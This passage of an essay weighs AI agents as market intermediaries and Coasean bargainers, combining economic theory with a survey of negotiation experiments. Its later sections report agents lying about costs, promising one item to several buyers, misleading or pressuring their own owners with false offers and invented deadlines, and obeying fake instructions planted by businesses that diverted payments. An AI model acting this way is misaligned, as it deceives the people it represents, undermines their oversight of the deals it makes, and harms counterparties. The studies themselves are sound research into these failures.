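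A later plan, *LLM Market Intermediaries*, is closer to a real outcome contract. The AI system would have $100 to spend for each participant, and organisers would be paid only if the participant reported a meaningful and positive experience. A control group would spend "their own funds in the regular market". If this means money from their own pockets, the comparison is unfair, because people tend to rate an evening more kindly when it cost them nothing. Giving the control group $100 each would fix that. Participants might also hesitate to give a bad report if it meant a friendly host would go unpaid.

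The Institute does not appear to have published any results. In August 2025, its *Looking for testers for a Social App* invited people to try an early app that suggests activities to do with friends, and said a contracting system would come later. *Full-Stack Alignment*, a paper Edelman co-wrote that appeared in December 2025, repeats the proposal but lists as open questions how to assess benefits without manipulation and how to divide the risk between buyers and sellers. The two essays from 2026 announce a third about remedies. It is therefore unclear whether the Institute has ever run the most important part of the pilot, in which a seller's pay depends on the outcome.

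The Institute has some evidence that AI interviews can draw out more than slogans. *Full-Stack Alignment* describes an earlier project in which a language model asked Americans how ChatGPT should respond to difficult requests, such as a question from a Christian girl considering an abortion. People who began with a fixed position often ended up talking about what they wanted for her, such as a chance to speak to a trusted mentor. Most participants (89%) considered the process and its result fair. This supports the idea that an AI assessor could find out what people want, but not that it could tell whether they got it.

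Even a successful pilot would not show that the system could work at a larger scale because, as the Institute acknowledges in its application, the 200 participants would not include the cheats and speculators who might ruin it. Austin Chen, who helped fund the project, suggested testing instead whether 200 people would find the tool useful enough to pay for it. That test would be harder to pass than a survey about free outings, but people sometimes pay for things that do them little good.

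### Keeping the intermediary honest

Sellers would have a reason to bribe an intermediary that decides how much they earn. Edelman and Klingefjord propose that intermediaries be audited non-profits, that several compete in each market, and that their assessments be open to inspection.

A non-profit intermediary would have no owners seeking a share of the money, but it would still need to attract sellers and might assess them too leniently. Who pays the assessor also matters, as the auditor experiments described later show. However, Klingefjord told Chen on Manifund that the Institute was planning a for-profit spin-off, which it wanted to design carefully so that bad incentives would not take it over.

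Competition helps only if consumers can tell a good intermediary from a bad one. They would probably judge by its members' reported satisfaction, the same proxy that coaching distorts. Competition also weakens bundling, because if ten intermediaries split the 10,000 learners equally, each would bargain for only 1,000.

Open assessments let outsiders catch a biased assessor, but they also let sellers prepare for them. An intermediary could publish its scoring method while keeping secret which users it will test and what it will ask them, much as schools usually publish a syllabus but not the exam questions. It would also have to change its measures when sellers learned to game them. A reader of the proposal expects sellers to resist, since the seller of a popular assistant could threaten to leave the intermediary, and most of the assistant's users would follow.

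The Institute lists entrenched incentives as a separate risk, and the Spanish example suggests why. A company that sells the pleasant assistant at a flat price makes $14 per user, and it would make $15 if it accepted the outcome contract and taught honestly. Few companies would rebuild a product and take on new risk for an extra dollar per user. A newcomer with few customers might, because the intermediary would bring it 10,000 at once.

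On The Jim Rutt Show, Edelman also worried that a successful intermediary, buying for tens of thousands of people, could become very powerful, and that someone might copy the idea without the safeguards. He is less worried about cheating, because many other researchers work on trust between AI agents and his institute prefers neglected topics. That division of labour is often sensible, but an outcome contract has to resist cheating from the start, because otherwise the seller may improve the reports instead of the product.

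In the same interview, Edelman argues that many races to the bottom would disappear if markets reflected what people value. Sugary breakfast cereals, for example, sell well to families who later regret the effects, and an intermediary might well help there. It might also help with TikTok if it represented every student at a university. Many users would pay for everyone to leave the platform, but no student can buy that alone.

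The two factories on the lake are different, because each knows what it wants and dumps its waste anyway. An intermediary also counts only the outcomes of the people it buys for. One that represents drivers will reward garages for keeping cars running, but it has no reason to reward them for cleaner exhaust unless the drivers care about the people who breathe it.

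## Could AI agents bargain over harms that markets ignore?

In "Coasean Bargaining at Scale", Krier proposes giving people who breathe the exhaust their own AI agents, which would charge for the harm based on what their owners object to and how strongly. He presents this as a vision rather than a system anyone has tried, so the best evidence on whether it could work comes from economic theory. Much of that evidence is discouraging for large groups.

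### A price for every street

Suppose a delivery company saves $4 by sending a truck down a street of 30 households. If each household's agent asks for 10 cents to accept the diesel fumes, the total is $3, so the company pays and the truck drives through. If one family has a child with asthma and its agent asks for $2, the total rises to $4.90 and the truck takes another route. No official has to decide how bad the fumes are or impose a ban that treats a mild nuisance and a serious illness alike.

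In Krier's version, the agents would also drop their prices in an emergency, for example when a neighbour in labour is on her way to hospital. He used to live in a part of London that closed its roads to cars at certain times, which annoyed taxi drivers and local shops. With agents, a taxi driver could pay a fee to cut through.

He would settle larger disputes the same way. If a developer wants to put up an ugly building, their agent has to find the price at which every homeowner would agree. If a factory wants to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could instantly form a coalition and name a single price.

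Krier keeps a role for the state as a "framework guarantor". Courts would make the trucking company pay the fees its agent had agreed to, and legislatures would still define property and crime. He also wants some questions decided by equal votes instead of money. His example is the character of a neighbourhood, but he describes the dispute over the ugly building, which also concerns a neighbourhood's character, as a simple matter of economics. Someone would have to decide which disputes go to the market and which to a vote, and that decision would often settle who wins.

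AI agents could make it cheaper to find people, contact them and draw up contracts. But bargaining could still fail, because each party privately knows what a deal is worth to them and can refuse to sign.

### Three residents and a developer

Krier proposes a bargaining club to deal with people who hold out for an absurd price. Each member privately tells the software the least they would accept, and the software turns these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. All members receive the same price. Krier argues that members don't benefit from inflating their figures, because doing so risks killing the deal and wouldn't increase their own payment.

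He doesn't give a formula for the common price. Suppose the club uses the highest of its members' minimum prices, which is the lowest price that satisfies everyone. Ana would accept 10, Ben 20 and Clara 60, and the site is worth 200 to the developer. If all three are honest, each receives 60, the developer pays 180 and the deal goes ahead.

Krier is right about Ana and Ben, who can't raise the price by claiming a little more. But Clara's claim sets the price. If she asks for 66, the total is 198 and the developer still accepts. All three then gain 6 each, so Ana and Ben have no reason to object.

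Clara wouldn't usually know that the site is worth 200, but she would probably still exaggerate her loss. Suppose she knows that her claim will set the price, and thinks the site is equally likely to be worth anything from 150 to 300. An honest claim of 60 gives an 80% chance of a deal, but it only covers her loss, so she gains nothing. Her best claim is 80, which raises the total to 240 and cuts the chance of a deal to 40%. Krier relies on the risk of losing the deal to keep people honest, but that risk is a weak deterrent for someone who would gain nothing by being honest.

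The club can fail even when nobody inflates their demand. If the site is worth 150 to the developer and the three residents would lose a total of 90, building on it would create a net gain of 60. But paying each resident a common price of 60 would cost the developer 180, so the deal would fail. In a club of a hundred, few members would expect to set the price, so Krier's claim would hold for most of them. But the developer would have to pay all hundred the price demanded by the most reluctant member.

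### Why a faster negotiator doesn't help

A better formula would solve some of these problems, but no formula solves them all. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved this for a sale between one buyer and one seller, of which the piano sale described earlier is an example. They assumed that:

- each side knows its own value but not the other's, and neither value is a clue to the other;
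- each value could fall anywhere in a range, and the two ranges overlap, so the parties can't be sure in advance whether a sale is worthwhile;
- both sides care only about their average gain in money;
- either side can walk away if it expects to lose;
- nobody outside the deal puts money in.

Under these conditions, no way of bargaining completes every worthwhile sale. The rules would have to give each side enough of the gain to make honesty its best choice, and the two amounts add up to more than the gain. In the piano example, where both values lie between 0 and 1, an outsider would have to add at least 1/6 on average, which equals the average gain from bargaining if every worthwhile sale went through.

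The proof applies to AI agents that exchange a million messages a second as well as to people haggling in a shop. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that a broker could reproduce the result of any strategic bargaining between two parties by asking both for their true values and then bargaining for them. So if no such broker can complete every worthwhile sale, no method of bargaining can either.

Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, says a designer can instead give up some worthwhile trades, a balanced budget or the parties' right to refuse. Aldridge also lists truthfulness, but giving it up doesn't help if the parties lie strategically, because the theorem already covers that case.

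For two parties, the loss is limited. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best possible rules always secure at least half of the potential gains. In the piano example, these rules secure 84%, because the lost sales are the ones with the least to gain. If high costs now prevent any deal, an agent that captured 84% of the gains would be a large improvement.

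The theorem also has exceptions. If a seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and a buyer's only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 completes every worthwhile sale. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that two parties can trade efficiently if they are risk-averse enough, or if their wealth affects their choices enough. *Efficiency with(out) intermediation in repeated bilateral trade* (2022) shows when two parties can avoid the loss by trading repeatedly. They can't if they are very impatient.

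Competition helps most. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites many studies in which trade approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows. A truck driver who passes every day and can choose among several streets is in a fairly good position, because residents who ask too much lose the fee to another street. The developer has no such choice, because the project needs one particular site and consent that only Clara can give.

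### A thousand residents

Bargaining becomes much harder as more people must consent. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) studies a proposal that needs everyone's agreement. Each person privately knows what the proposal would be worth to them, and knowing one person's value doesn't help predict another's. Under mild further conditions, the chance that the group agrees to a worthwhile proposal falls towards zero as the group grows. In one of the paper's examples, this happens even though everyone knows that the proposal should go ahead.

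For example, suppose a building would cost each resident 10 or 20, with equal probability, and would be worth 18 per resident to the developer. The average loss is 15, so in a large group the building is almost certainly worthwhile.

Let *p* be the chance of a deal when a resident claims a loss of 10, and *q* the chance when she claims 20. A resident who would really lose 20 takes part only if she receives at least 20*q* on average. A resident who would lose 10 could also claim 20, collecting at least 20*q* and losing only 10*q*, for a gain of at least 10*q*. For her to do as well by claiming honestly, she must receive at least 10*p* to cover her expected loss, plus that 10*q*. If half the residents are of each kind, payments average at least 5*p* + 15*q* per resident, while the developer can afford 9*p* + 9*q*. The money is therefore sufficient only if *q* is at most two-thirds of *p*, so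 a claim of 20 must cut the chance of a deal by at least a third.

One claim can easily make that much difference in a group of three, but not in a group of a thousand, unless the chance of a deal is already close to zero. The table shows the best result any voluntary rule could achieve without outside money.

| Residents | Chance that the building is worthwhile | Best possible chance of a deal |
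|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 78% |
| 10 | 99% | 62% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 6% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | less than one in a billion |

Kominers and Weyl (2011), in *Concordance among holdouts*, give the general reason: a person with no substantial influence on the outcome can demand the whole gain. Each of the thousand residents can safely claim 20, but the developer has only 18 for each.

This is a serious problem for Krier's coalition of 10,000 residents. Software could collect their claims in a second, but it couldn't make the residents honest. The same problem arises in his example of a billionaire who wants to close a public beach for a party and must make an offer to everyone who would have used it.

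*Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (2026) notes that how much this matters depends on the cost per person and the spread of values. If the building were worth 21 per resident, the developer could pay everyone 20 and nobody's private information would matter. A project with a huge benefit and mild side effects could therefore go ahead with a flat payment, and agents would be useful mainly for delivering the payment.

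Group size is also less of a problem when the total cost grows slowly as people join. *Strength in Numbers* (2021) studies public goods, such as a park, that a group funds together. If the cost grows faster than the square root of the number of people, the chance of agreement falls to zero as the group grows. If it grows more slowly, the right rules make agreement almost certain. Residents might therefore manage to pay for a sensor whose cost hardly depends on their number, but not to compensate each other for smoke.

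Large groups also make the starting rights more important. Krier concedes that bargaining needs an agreed default, such as a right to make noise or a right to quiet, and leaves the choice to existing law and democratic politics. He says his system works under either default and that the default changes who ends up richer. *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining* (Segal and Whinston, 2013) examines how the default also affects whether bargaining reaches an efficient result.

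In the example, a thousand residents with a veto would block a building that ought to go ahead. Suppose instead that the developer has the right to build, and the building is worth only 12 per resident. The residents should pay him not to build, since they lose 15 each on average. But any resident can claim to lose only 10 without much affecting the outcome, so the group can't raise more than about 10 each, and the developer builds. In both cases, bargaining leaves the law's default in place.

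### What each repair costs

The choice of rule matters a great deal for three residents. The table uses the earlier example of Ana, Ben and Clara, who would lose 10, 20 and 60 from a building worth 150 to the developer.

| What each resident receives | Ana, Ben, Clara | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The highest claim | 60, 60, 60 | The developer can't afford 180, so the deal fails |
| Their own claim | 10, 20, 60 if honest | Each gains by claiming more |
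| The most they could have claimed without stopping the deal | 70, 80, 120 | Someone else has to find at least 120 |
| An equal share, with a charge for changing the outcome | 50, 50, 50 | Clara loses 10 and has no free veto |

Paying people the most they could have claimed makes honesty their best strategy, because each person's payment depends only on what the others say. But the payments total 270. Even if the developer hands over all 150, taxpayers would have to pay the remaining 120, which is twice the 60 that the building adds.

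The rule in the last row is a simplified version of one that Kominers and Weyl designed. It fixes the shares in advance, and anyone whose claim changes the decision pays for the harm this does to the others. Clara could stop the building by claiming more than 120, but Ana and Ben would then miss out on gains of 40 and 30. She would have to pay 70 to avoid a loss of 10, so she does better by telling the truth. If she would really lose 200, she would pay the 70 and stop the building. This would be the right outcome because the building would do more harm than good, yet a simple majority vote would have approved it.

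This rule is coercive because Clara must either accept less than she loses or pay to refuse. A developer who guessed that the residents' losses totalled 90 would also offer little more than that, leaving her with 30. Kominers and Weyl limit the harm by guaranteeing each owner at least the best estimate of their loss that can be made from other people's information. *Fairness and partial coercion in land assembly* (Chaturvedi, 2020) proposes another partly coercive rule, under which every landowner gets the same price per unit of area. AI could help by improving the estimates of each owner's loss. If the plans and the neighbours' information showed that Clara's windows faced the building, her preset share could be larger.

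Krier proposes two further remedies for holdouts, both of which also restrict the right to refuse. One is an "option fee", a regular charge on the price an owner claims. Each extra unit Clara claims brings her one more unit if the deal happens, so the fee removes her incentive to overstate her loss only if its rate matches the chance of a deal. If that chance is 2% a year, she must pay 1.20 a year to keep a quiet street she never offered to sell. A lower fee leaves her some incentive to overstate, and a higher one pushes her to claim less than she would lose.

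His other remedy is to require a coalition that vetoes a project to compensate everyone else for what they lose from the veto, such as people who would have paid lower rents. Those people need agents too, and their agents would have the same reason to exaggerate. Either remedy might be better than letting one person block a useful building. But if residents have to pay to refuse, the exchange is no longer purely voluntary, and its being voluntary was supposed to be the advantage over a planning authority.

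A regulator could also skip the bargaining. Andrei and Garlappi (2025), in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, propose paying or charging each firm according to how far its action differs from the average:

payment = (firm's action − average action) × price

The price depends on a result that everyone can observe, such as total emissions. If three firms cut their smoke by 2, 4 and 6 units and the price is 5, the firm that cut least pays 10 and the firm that cut most receives 10, so the payments balance. No firm has to reveal what it knows, and in Andrei and Garlappi's model the scheme does better than a tax based only on public information. The regulator still has to know how much society values cleaner air, and firms can't opt out. In the model, firms unanimously support the scheme only before they learn their own circumstances.

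### Would rival firms sign?

Bargaining can fail even when no values are hidden. In the layoff trap described earlier, everyone knows all the relevant numbers, yet seven firms automate 65% of their tasks although all seven would earn more at 35%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas hold that costless negotiation wouldn't help, even if every worker had an AI agent to bargain for her.

They argue that bargaining between a firm and its workers would leave out the rival firms that automation harms. When a firm automates, its laid-off workers spend less, which reduces its rivals' sales, but the workers have no reason to bargain on the rivals' behalf. Severance and other payments to laid-off workers narrow the gap between what firms do and what would be best for them jointly, but close it only if they replace all the spending the workers would otherwise have cut.

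That conclusion has limits, because severance also raises the cost of each layoff and lowers the level of automation that would suit the owners. In the earlier example, with a wage of $1,000 per task, severance of $323 would bring automation down to the original 35%, much as a tax would. Firms would agree to pay it only if workers had a legal right to refuse replacement, so this outcome also depends on the starting rights.

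For deals between firms, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas calculate what happens if some of them form a pact and choose the automation rate that maximises their joint profit. The firms outside carry on at 65%. With the same numbers as before, profits per task compared with no automation are:

| Firms in the pact | Members automate | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | $16 |
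| 2 | 60% | $18 | $21 |
| 3 | 55% | $21 | $31 |
| 4 | 50% | $28 | $46 |
| 6 | 40% | $48 | $91 |
| 7 | 35% | $61 | – |

Only a pact among all seven firms closes the gap. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give several reasons why such a pact wouldn't form or last. The most important are that a member gains by breaking its promise and that rivals can't observe how much a firm automates.

Both reasons assume the firms can't make a binding contract, whereas Coase's argument assumes they can. The costs of checking and enforcing a deal normally count as transaction costs, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas are using a narrow definition of the term when they conclude that the obstacle is incentives, "not transaction costs". If payroll and purchasing records are good enough for their automation tax, a contract could let an independent auditor check the same records.

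But binding contracts wouldn't be enough, because firms could still stay out. A fourth firm earns $31 outside a pact of three and $28 inside a pact of four, so the pact stops at three members, who still automate 55%. Dixit and Olson (1997) argue more generally, in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, that even if enforcement costs nothing, people can choose not to join the negotiations and may benefit from a deal made without them. Paltseva and Ellingsen, in *Confining the Coase Theorem*, find that binding contracts always produce efficient results for two parties, but not always for three or more who are free to stay out.

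A contract that takes effect only if all seven firms sign would work only if the firms could bind themselves not to renegotiate. If the condition held, refusing would leave a firm with $16 instead of $61. But if one firm refused anyway, the other six would earn $48 each by going ahead without it and only $16 by giving up. They would be tempted to drop the condition, and the firm that refused would then earn $91. Dixit and Olson found that full cooperation is possible in their model too, but that even very small transaction costs can destroy it. AI might therefore help more here than its critics expect, since reducing a small cost to almost nothing could matter a lot.

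### Money, effort and signatures

Krier accepts that rich people might have better agents at first. He expects computing to become so cheap that the difference hardly matters, just as a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. In the meantime, governments could pay for a basic agent for everyone, as they pay for public defenders, or hand out vouchers like those Swedish families use to choose a school. He would be generous with vouchers for healthcare, education and democratic decisions, but not for parking disputes.

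Vouchers for agents would give poor people a competent negotiator but no more money to negotiate with. A poor family might let trucks past for 5 cents each, while a rich family that the exhaust harms just as much holds out for $5. The trucks would then take the poor family's street, even if every agent negotiated well. Krier acknowledges the problem with the example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply because he needs cash now. Equal votes or firm legal limits on pollution would protect such people better than vouchers, though they would also prevent some of the trades that make his proposal attractive.

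Some readers who commented on Krier's essay on the site of its publisher, the Cosmos Institute, doubted that making things easier is always good. One pointed out that the effort something takes can show how much a person cares. AI has made it trivial to send out hundreds of tailored job applications, so employers now learn less about an applicant from an application. Similarly, fifty thousand automatically filed objections to a building are much weaker evidence that people mind it than fifty people giving up an evening to object. A market could require a deposit instead, but a deposit is a much smaller sacrifice for a rich person. The same reader thought that AI interviewers might improve hiring again, so the net effect is uncertain.

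Another reader warned of bottlenecks as bargaining increases. Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* also argues that bargaining at this scale creates new coordination problems.

Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, imagines agents writing a 20,000-page contract that covers more possibilities than any person could understand. He asks who would sign it, whether the signer should be liable for terms they can't read, and how anyone would know that an agent really represents the party it claims to. He also expects people inside a company to hide information from its agents when doing so benefits them. He thinks institutions can adapt, as they did to the large corporation, but that the benefits of agents may lag many years behind their abilities.

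Krier rules out bargaining over catastrophic risks because a terrorist with a pathogen doesn't want a deal and no payment could compensate for a threat to civilisation. He leaves such risks to the state, which would have to forbid some actions, although he admits that rulers can't easily bind themselves to their promises.

He expects people to start with small things, such as the office thermostat, household chores and shared space in a block of flats. These are sensible places to start whatever one thinks of the larger vision, because few people are involved, they deal with each other repeatedly, and a failed negotiation does little harm.

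## How well do AI agents bargain for people today?

Most experiments with AI agents involve ordinary buying and selling, which is easier to set up and score than a dispute over smoke. They still test abilities that Krier's proposal relies on. An agent has to learn what its owner wants, find someone to deal with, recognise a deal that suits both sides and avoid giving too much away. Some companies already use such agents. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart uses software to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers.

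Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the closest of the experiments to everyday life. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 of its employees and gave each $100 to spend. Its model Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each employee's agent then traded on the office messaging system without consulting the employee. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods. In a survey afterwards, 46% said they would pay for such a service.

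An agent can't learn everything relevant about its owner from a ten-minute interview. One agent bought its owner a snowboard he already had, and another made up a recent house move while arranging a day out with a dog. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, so the trial provides little evidence about trades between strangers who might gain by cheating.

### Better agents get better prices

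Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and only one run counted. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. Each gap is about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. A broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did.

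The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that it favoured neither side. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance. People may not have noticed because little money was at stake. They took part in between five and six deals each, so a weaker agent cost them about $14, and they probably cared more about which things they ended up with. Losing the same eighth of the price would matter much more on a house or a salary, but someone who saw only the final price would still have no way of knowing what a better agent would have got.

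Stronger models have since replaced both of these. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ranked 39 models on several games, including one in which two models divide books, hats and basketballs. Each model knows what the items are worth to itself but not to the other, and both get nothing if they don't agree in time. The table gives some of the ratings from November 2026. The last column is calculated from the ratings and counts a draw as half a win, so 50% would be an even match.

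| Model | Bargaining rating | Cost per turn | Expected score against Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 317 | 31.5¢ | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 252 | 5.6¢ | 41% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 246 | 6.4¢ | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 243 | 1.3¢ | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 234 | 2.9¢ | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 163 | 0.2¢ | 29% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 142 | 0.1¢ | 27% |

Opus still bargains better than Haiku, so the inequality in Project Deal wasn't limited to the 2025 models. But a good agent needn't be expensive. Sonnet 5.5 costs 4% as much per turn as Gemini 4 Carbon and should still win about 40% of the points against it. This lends some support to Krier's hope that cheap computing will make the differences between rich and poor people's agents unimportant.

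*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (October 2026) is less encouraging for that hope. It reports that small models trained specifically to sell, with 12 and 31 billion parameters, scored 0.60 and 0.62, while Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, which had no such training, scored 0.52 and 0.50. A delivery company that negotiates thousands of times a day could afford to train its own specialized model, but a household would probably use a general one, and a voucher for a basic agent wouldn't close that gap.

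General models also pay more than they need to. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models buy stock from simulated suppliers. A model that accepted the supplier's first quote would have won half of the bargaining range. Claude Opus 4.7 did best with 81%, and Kimi K2.6 did worst with 60%.

The company whose model an owner chooses, and the instructions the owner gives it, can matter as much as the model's general ability. When Liang and Xu had models bargain against copies of themselves, the buyer got an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen's strongest model was good at reaching efficient deals, but as a seller it kept only 27% of the gains against other companies' models. What the agents were told about the cost of waiting mattered even more, accounting for 90% of the explained variation in how they split the gains. Anthropic,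 however, found no measurable benefit from telling an agent to haggle hard.

### Do agents make the deals worth making?

A better price for one side is a worse price for the other, so negotiating a better price doesn't make people as a whole better off. Whether agents reach the deals that benefit both sides matters more for correcting an externality.

Liang and Xu tested this in a simplified supply chain. A seller makes a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer can resell it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high or low. The two agents have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. The benchmark is what perfectly rational bargainers would do if each drew the right conclusions from the other's offers. The table covers 2,160 of the study's 9,840 negotiations. In those 2,160, nine models each bargained against a copy of themselves. The strongest models were GPT-5.2,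 Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max.

| | Strongest models | Middle models | Weakest models | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of possible gains achieved | 98.9% | 96.4% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Average rounds | 3.25 | 2.93 | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| Share of gains left after a charge for delay | 65.3% | 68.0% | 65.4% | 96.4% |
| Contracts that lose money for one side | 0.0% | 0.6% | 19.2% | none |

The penalty for delay makes the agents look far worse. If gains shrink by 10% a round, a deal worth 100 in the first round is worth only 81 in the third, and the agents usually needed about three rounds. The penalty would be realistic if a person had to approve every offer, but a round between two agents takes seconds, and Liang and Xu treat the penalty as a stress test. Without it, the strongest models were already within about 1% of the best possible result, so newer models have little room to improve on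 this task.

The task is easier than many real negotiations, however, because the product always sells for twice what it costs, so both sides know that some deal is worthwhile. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, described in the previous section, applies when the parties can't be sure that a worthwhile deal exists.

*Who Should Know What?* (2026) gives an example closer to the theorem. An item cost the seller 22.4 and was worth 26.6 to the buyer. The seller, Claude Sonnet 5, asked for 45 and then 34, and made a false claim about its cost. GPT-5.1, the buyer, offered up to 26, which would have gained the seller 3.6, but the seller refused and both got nothing. The total gain from the trade would have been only 4.2, similar to the small trades lost in the piano example. In another example, a Sonnet 5 buyer agreed to pay 55 for something worth 41.4 to it, and only an automatic check stopped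 the sale. Two examples don't show how often this happens, but they show that a fairly recent model can refuse a profitable trade and agree to a losing one.

A neutral go-between might save some of these deals. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) tests a model that draws out both sides' interests but never bargains. Earlier studies the paper cites found that people could exploit AI negotiators by being persistent, and that the models gave way where a person would have held out. A go-between avoids these weaknesses because it doesn't bargain, but each side would still have a reason to exaggerate to it.

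### More choice and more traders

Agents also have to find the right trading partner. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft, simulated markets with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by agents. A customer might want a certain Mexican dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating. A purchase was worth twice the average price to the customer if it met every requirement, and nothing otherwise.

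When the researchers gave each customer's agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gains for customers. The agents did worse with an ordinary keyword search, although the leading models still did better than buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right menu. Increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 cut customers' gains by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

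Agents also accepted offers much too quickly. They chose the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third, which typically gave the fastest business a 10-fold to 30-fold advantage. Taking the first offer hurts customers if the best business answers slowly, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that it helps explain the losses from longer lists. If customers' agents behave like this, businesses will spend money on answering faster instead of on better food.

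Some of the simulated businesses tried to mislead customers' agents with invented awards and reviews, scare stories about competitors, or text made to look like instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two small open models were easy to fool, and some of the fake instructions led them to send all of their payments to the businesses that used them.

These models are now more than a year old, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in the test of longer lists, so its 44% loss probably overstates how badly current agents perform. Their haste may be harder to fix, since *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (July 2026) still describes leading models as fixating on the bids they already have instead of looking for other buyers.

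In a blog post, Imas and Krishnan tested whether AI agents could trade without money. Each agent started with one good and wanted a different one. This gets difficult with as few as three traders. For example, one might have apples and want a chicken, another have a chicken and want a toothbrush, and a third have a toothbrush and want apples. No swap between two of them gives both what they want, so someone has to accept a good only to trade it away.

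Barter worked with two agents, but the success rate fell below 50% with 8 to 12. A central planner helped only slightly. Letting the agents issue IOUs didn't help much either, and they never began to use the IOUs as money. When Imas and Krishnan added money and an exchange that accepted bids and offers, the success rate rose to 100%.

They partly blame the number of possible pairs, which grows with the square of the number of agents. This is much slower than exponential growth, though people often loosely call it exponential. Doubling the number of agents from 12 to 24 raises the number of pairs from 66 to 276. If the number of pairs doubled with each of those 12 added agents, it would reach about 270,000.

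A computer can check 66 pairs instantly, so the number of pairs can't be the whole explanation. A planner who knew what everyone wanted could hand each good to whoever wanted it with a few lines of code. The failure therefore probably comes from the models, which the post describes only as state of the art, or from how the experiment let them act. Newer models might succeed. The agents succeeded with money, but the exchange worked without friction, and prices stayed fixed in the run with eight agents. The experiment shows that agents do much better with a ready-made market, but not that they can work out what things should cost.

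### Lying to the other side and to the owner

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *BazaarBench*, studied what agents do when they can cheat. They simulated second-hand markets, each with 100 agents, for 30 days, then tested five models for another week as the agents of 20 of the traders. They told the agents to list only what they owned and to describe it truthfully, but all five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. Setting sales targets and deadlines raised the number of such attempts from 71 to 107.

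Wang and colleagues also told the agents to exploit other traders. With GPT-5.4, the share of agreed sales that went through even though the item was missing or worse than described rose from 14% to 55%. With the newer GPT-5.5, it rose only from 13% to 16%. An honest owner might worry less about their own agent than about the other side's, whose instructions only the other side can see.

Market rules can remove much of the incentive to cheat. Average weekly earnings per agent rose from $20 to $33 when the instructions called for cheating. Wang and colleagues then recalculated the earnings as if buyers who inspected an item always spotted the problem and refused to buy it. Under that assumption, honest agents earned $17.65 and dishonest ones $18.18, a difference of only 53 cents. The simulated platform also let sellers accept several offers for one item. Reserving the item for the first buyer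 would prevent most cases of promising it to more than one buyer, whichever model the seller used.

Agents sometimes mislead their own owners too. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In some negotiations, the agent worked alone from written instructions. In others, it could consult its owner, played by another model, and needed the owner's consent to any deal.

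Letting an agent consult its owner raised that side's payout by 13.7% on average, but by only 1.7% for Sonnet 5, which could be due to chance. The largest gains came in games about a single price or a fixed sum of money, where one side gains at the other's expense. Payouts did not rise significantly in two games where both sides could benefit by trading items they valued differently.

But in 14.3% of the games with an owner present, the agent misled or pressured that owner. One agent reported an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48, and another invented a two-minute deadline. Agents also became about twice as likely to mislead or pressure the other side. These tactics didn't bring better results, and agents used them even when the owner sent only neutral messages such as "I'll leave it to you". Asking for the owner's approval is therefore a weak safeguard if the owner knows only what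 the agent reports. The owner, or a separate program, needs to see the actual offers.

### Harm to people outside the deal

None of these experiments includes a third party harmed by a deal, which is the problem that pricing an externality is meant to address. Nobody is worse off when one Anthropic employee sells another a bag of ping-pong balls. A buyer in BazaarBench who is promised an item that is no longer available loses out, but they chose to enter the market and could have refused the offer. Each deal was also between only two parties, whereas Krier's coalition against a factory would need terms that suit 10,000 residents.

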